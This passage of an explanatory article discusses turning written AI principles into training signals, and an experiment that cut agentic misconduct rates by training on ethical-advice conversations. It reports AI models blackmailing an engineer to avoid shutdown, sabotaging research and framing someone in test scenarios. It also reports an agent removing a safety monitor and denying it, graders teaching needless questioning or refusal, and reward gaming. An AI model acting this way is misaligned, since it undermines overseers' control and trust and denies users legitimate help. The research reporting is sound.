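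Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also states values in prose. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. He also criticises many of the Spec's new examples because the considerations in them all favour the same answer, so readers learn little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness because the Spec's values often conflict. Honesty and care have no numerical weights, so a reader has to learn from examples how to trade one against the other.

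### Turning prose back into a training signal

A training algorithm cannot optimise written principles, so somebody has to convert them into scores or examples. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intended to use the first version of the Spec as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also planned to explore how far models could learn from the document directly.

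A language model can do the grading instead. Suppose a grader reads the passage about the angry email and scores three replies. Sending the email without comment gets 0.5, asking whether the user would rather wait until morning gets 0.9, and refusing to send it gets 0.1. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to ask. The scores specify how strongly to prefer asking over obeying immediately, which the passage left open. If the grader also prefers a question for routine emails, the agent will learn to bother users with unnecessary questions.

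The grader's interpretation of the principles is therefore the proxy, and it can contain the same errors as other AI judgments. An agent may also learn to seek the grader's approval instead of following the principles. Marklund and colleagues give a reward derived from a constitution as an example of a proxy for a coding agent, so their theorem also applies to written values once a developer turns them into a fixed score for outcomes.

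Developers can also use a document to produce text for the model to imitate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic did this with conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma:

1. They divided the constitution into sections, so that different prompts could address each one.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
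3. Claude drafted the user's request, then reviewed and improved it.
4. Claude answered the request with extra instructions to respond in line with the constitution.
5. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

### Evidence that principles carry over

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to fix a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios that gave an AI agent a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically, some models did so, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often models did this in three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included accounts of them.

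The table shows the average rate of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
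| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the AI turning down an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. Adding the reasons worked much better than demonstrating the right choice alone. The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 of the text, although they were much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI can only reply.

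The advice data also led to better results on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests had reduced misconduct on the tests but not on separate audit measures, so a developer who relied on such training could hide a problem without fixing it.

Without the final rewriting step, models trained on the advice data misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than models with no extra training. The topic of the conversations therefore doesn't explain the improvement by itself. But rewriting may have changed the quality of the answers in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

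In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. They think the model originally misbehaved because its safety training covered too few situations in which the AI acts on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

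The improvements also survived later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach the model to avoid harm. This was a favourable test, because the rewards encouraged behaviour consistent with the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training tasks encourage that. They say developers still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. Their controlled experiments mainly used the smaller models, and a rate near zero on these tests cannot rule out misconduct elsewhere.

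Seven months later, Anthropic was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also included training that failed to carry over, but it suggests that the success with advice conversations is not typical.

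Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A developer may then see a model act correctly without knowing whether it applied a principle or recognised a familiar test.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A week before that statement, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company is exploring new ways to train models on the values but has not yet shared the results.

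### Choosing among the approaches

| Approach | What stands in for the goal | What people must provide | What performance it gives up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring under uncertainty | Beliefs about what people want and how often they err | Informed decisions on the agent's proposals | Speed, and good proposals if the agent is too unsure | A confident agent overrides a correct objection |
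| Imitation | Recorded actions | Many good demonstrations | Anything the demonstrators would not do | It copies mistakes and gets lost in new situations |
| Approval | A supervisor's forecast | A judgement of each proposed action, or enough judgements to train a grader | Good ideas the supervisor cannot follow | Persuasive proposals, or harmless steps that add up to harm |
| Side-effect penalty | A measure of change from a baseline | A task reward, a baseline and a weight | Large changes that would be beneficial | The agent undoes good effects or causes harm that the measure misses |
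| Written principles | A grader's or editor's reading of the text | Clear principles and examples of hard cases | Tasks the agent needlessly questions or refuses | Good conduct does not extend beyond familiar situations |

The approaches differ most in how much they let an agent discover. A designer who needs new ideas can separate the search from the actions that follow it. For example, a drug-design agent could search freely for molecules that score well in a simulator, while chemists approve each one before any laboratory makes it. With this outcome-based score, the agent could find molecules that no chemist had imagined. The chemists would still need to recognise a dangerous molecule, which is hardest when it is of a kind they have never seen.
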